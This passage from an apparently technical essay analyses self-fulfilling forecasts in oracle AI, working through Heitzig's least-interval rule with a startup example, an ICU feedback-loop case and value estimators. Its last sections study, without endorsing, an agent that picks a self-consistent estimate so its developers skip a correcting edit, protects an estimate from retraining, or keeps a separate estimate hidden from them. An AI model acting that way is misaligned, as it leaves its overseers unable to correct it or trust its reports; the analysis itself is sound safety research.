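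If g never decreases, one could apply the theorem to g directly and publish the lowest self-consistent number, but the answer would then depend on how the question is worded. Suppose 0.1 and 0.9 are both self-consistent forecasts of success. The lowest answer to "Will it succeed?" is 0.1, but the lowest answer to "Will it fail?" is also 0.1, which implies a 0.9 chance of success. Heitzig's rule gives matching answers to both questions because inclusion doesn't favour low numbers over high ones.

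### From the baseline to an equilibrium

We can calculate the set, which the theorem doesn't do, by applying F repeatedly, starting with the empty set. The first application gives {a}, and the second gives {a, g(a)}. After that, F also includes reactions to sets of two or more values, so the next three stages can have up to 4, 16 and 65,536 members. The values may also approach a limit without reaching it. Heitzig therefore restricts the answers to closed sets, which contain their limits, and shows that the stages then converge to the least fixed point if f is continuous.

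The calculation becomes much simpler if every answer has to be an interval. Heitzig assumes that g is continuous and never decreases, and that there is no overshoot, which means that the reaction to a set lies within the range of the reactions to the single values in it. His interval theorem then says that the least self-consistent interval runs from the baseline a to the number p* that the sequence

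a, g(a), g(g(a)), …

approaches. Under these assumptions, F turns an interval from l to u into one from min(a, g(l)) to max(a, g(u)), so the two ends move independently. If g(a) is below a, the upper end stays at the baseline while the lower end follows the sequence down to p*. Ordinary retraining that started from the baseline would go through the same numbers, but the oracle computes them before publishing anything.

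Suppose a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer too. In Heitzig's example, a single forecast p leads to a probability of success of

g(p) = p − (25/36)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(3p + 1).

Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 come true. The slopes there are about 0.49, 1.17 and 0.79, so 0.8 is unstable. A forecast slightly below it leads to a still lower probability, and repeated refitting moves the estimate all the way down to 0.1. Without a forecast, the startup has a 0.4 chance of success. From this baseline the sequence is

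0.4, 0.308, 0.227, 0.170, 0.136, 0.118, …

which approaches 0.1.

Heitzig assumes that a wide answer unsettles the founder and pulls the result back towards the baseline. If a set has midpoint m and width w, then

f(C) = (1 − 0.6w)g(m) + 0.6w × 0.4.

If any closed set can be an answer, the least of the self-consistent sets contains everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus sparse, separate points up to 0.4. It excludes 0.8 and 0.9 because the iteration starts below 0.8 and never gets past it.

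Heitzig attributes the gaps between the points to overshoot, but his formula produces no overshoot between 0.1 and 0.4. For a set of width w in that range, uncertainty raises the outcome at most 0.18w above g(m), while the highest reaction to a single value in the set is at least 0.247w above it. He gives a better explanation elsewhere, which is that nothing fills in the values between the points the iteration reaches unless the answer has to be an interval. With that requirement, the least answer in the example is exactly 0.1 to 0.4.

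He also offers an even-handed variant, the smallest self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every self-consistent number. In the example, this set is the interval from 0.1 to 0.9. His formula gives the following results for the startup.

| What the oracle publishes | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 to 0.4 (the least interval) | 0.22 |
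| 0.1 to 0.9 (the even-handed variant) | 0.41 |

Each interval contains the probability that results from publishing it. But publishing the least interval nearly halves the founder's chances compared with publishing nothing, and the oracle's preferences play no part in this.

### Where choices come back in

The baseline determines which equilibrium the least interval leads to. If there were no overshoot and the baseline were 0.79 instead of 0.4, the answer would be 0.1 to 0.79. With a baseline of 0.81, it would be 0.81 to 0.9. An error of 0.02 in the predictor's estimate of the baseline could therefore turn an encouraging answer into a nearly useless one. The baseline also depends on how people interpret silence, since investors who are used to getting a forecast may take a refusal to answer as bad news.

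Heitzig rejects the alternative of extending the interval from the baseline to the nearest stable equilibrium, because the result need not be self-consistent. For example, a baseline of 0.6 is closer to 0.9 than to 0.1, so the interval would be 0.6 to 0.9. But a founder who reads this and plans for 0.6 will succeed with probability 0.54, which is outside the interval.

The search leaves the oracle nothing to select, but still uses numbers from a trained network. Heitzig would train that network only to predict what follows each possible answer, and would stop any training signal from passing back through the search. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that the incentive to make the world more predictable doesn't depend on reaching a fixed point, so a rule for selecting fixed points doesn't remove it. The proposal therefore still needs the kind of training the previous section described.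 People also have to choose between the least answer and the even-handed one. Heitzig considers either acceptable for his purpose if they choose in advance, but leaves open which is better.

The answers can be wider than necessary. The project team has only one self-consistent estimate, 0.5, so there is no choice between estimates to remove. But if the team would succeed 30 per cent of the time without a report, the least interval is 0.3 to 0.5, because the answer always includes the baseline. An oracle could avoid this by publishing a single number when exactly one is self-consistent, and a set only when there are several. It would then have to search the whole range for fixed points, whereas the interval theorem needs only one sequence.

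A harder problem is that the oracle learns only how people react to the answers it publishes. If it always tells founders "0.1 to 0.4", it will learn that about 22 per cent of their startups succeed, but not how many would succeed after a forecast of 0.4, 0.31 or 0.23, which it needed to know to calculate the interval. Heitzig lists this as an open question.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how the same gap in the records could harm patients. Suppose doctors refuse ECMO, a treatment in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body, to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 per cent. If the model puts people who have had stem-cell transplants in this group, none of them will receive the treatment. The machines may improve enough to save many of these patients, but the records won't show it. Doctors would discover the change if they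 occasionally departed from the rule. The equivalent for the startup oracle would be to publish other forecasts at random, which would mean telling some founders that they have a 0.1 chance and so making it true.

Finally, a planner who uses an interval may still have to reduce it to one number. If the alternative to the startup is sure to be worth 0.45 on the same scale, the interval from 0.1 to 0.4 is enough to reject the startup. If the alternative is worth 0.25, a planner who uses the lower end will reject the startup, one who uses the upper end will choose it, and one who uses the midpoint will be indifferent. Planning on the midpoint gives a success rate of 0.18, and planning on 0.4 gives 0.31. Both rates fall inside the interval, as the rule guarantees, but neither equals the estimate the planner used. Only 0.1 produces a success rate equal to itself, so a planner who insists on an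 accurate single estimate has to use the lowest one in the interval.

Sets work better when the decision depends on a comparison with a threshold. Heitzig suggests that a guardrail could release an answer, withhold it or refer it to someone else, depending on the upper end of an interval for the probability of harm.

### When the agent acts on the estimate

Both proposals concern systems that answer people's questions, so applying them to a value estimator whose agent acts on the estimate is an extrapolation. The consistency condition carries over unchanged, so the estimate v should equal the return that the world model predicts if the estimator outputs v. As in the realistic value function, that return would be evaluated using the agent's present goal, and the prediction would cover what the agent will actually do, including after any edit.

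Sets are harder to use here. A planner compares many options and normally needs one number for each. An estimator also outputs values for many situations, which may all affect one another, so the answer is a region in a space with one dimension per value. Heitzig shows that a finite family of shapes can approximate every convex region in d dimensions to within 3d/k, where k sets how fine the family is. But fitting a shape with his method requires measuring the region in (2k + 1)ᵈ − 1 directions. An accuracy of 0.01 takes about 1.4 million directions for two values and about 6 × 10³⁷ for ten. The method is therefore practical for a few important forecasts but not for an entire value table.

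There is also a reason to let an agent choose among self-consistent estimates, even though that freedom is dangerous in an oracle. The choice can be part of ordinary planning. Take the project with g(v) = v² again, and suppose that the agent does all the work itself. If it estimates 0, it will abandon the project, and if it estimates 1, it will work hard and succeed. An agent that knows this and adopts the estimate of 1 has decided to do the project properly. Under the least-interval rule, a baseline of 0.5 would give an answer of 0 to 0.5, which excludes the only good plan. The agent would still have to protect the estimate of 1 from retraining, because that estimate is unstable.

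The case is different when the agent's developers read the estimate. In the earlier example of the edit that would make an agent idle, carrying on was worth 0.6 by the present goal and the edit was worth 0.1. Suppose the developers always make the edit if the agent's estimate is below 0.3 and never make it if the estimate is above 0.5, with the probability falling in a straight line between the two. Estimates of 0.1 and 0.6 are then both self-consistent and completely stable. (A third, at about 0.43, is unstable.)

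An agent that chooses by its present goal will report 0.6, and the developers will leave it alone. If its projects are harmful and the edit is a correction, the agent has used an accurate forecast to prevent that correction. If the developers apply the harm criterion, with H defined as the damage the projects do, the scaffold will publish 0.1 and the edit will go ahead. Under the least-interval rule, the result depends on how the developers respond to silence. If they would make the edit half the time, the baseline is 0.35 and the interval runs from 0.1 to 0.35. If they would make it 30 per cent of the time, the baseline is 0.45 and the interval runs from 0.45 to 0.6.

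These examples suggest letting the agent's present goal choose among self-consistent estimates when the choice affects only the agent's own effort, and using a rule that people wrote in advance when it also affects whether they correct the agent. But the estimate that keeps the agent working on a project is often the same one that the developers check. The agent could keep a separate estimate for its own planning, but the developers would then decide on the edit without seeing the number that drives the agent's behaviour.
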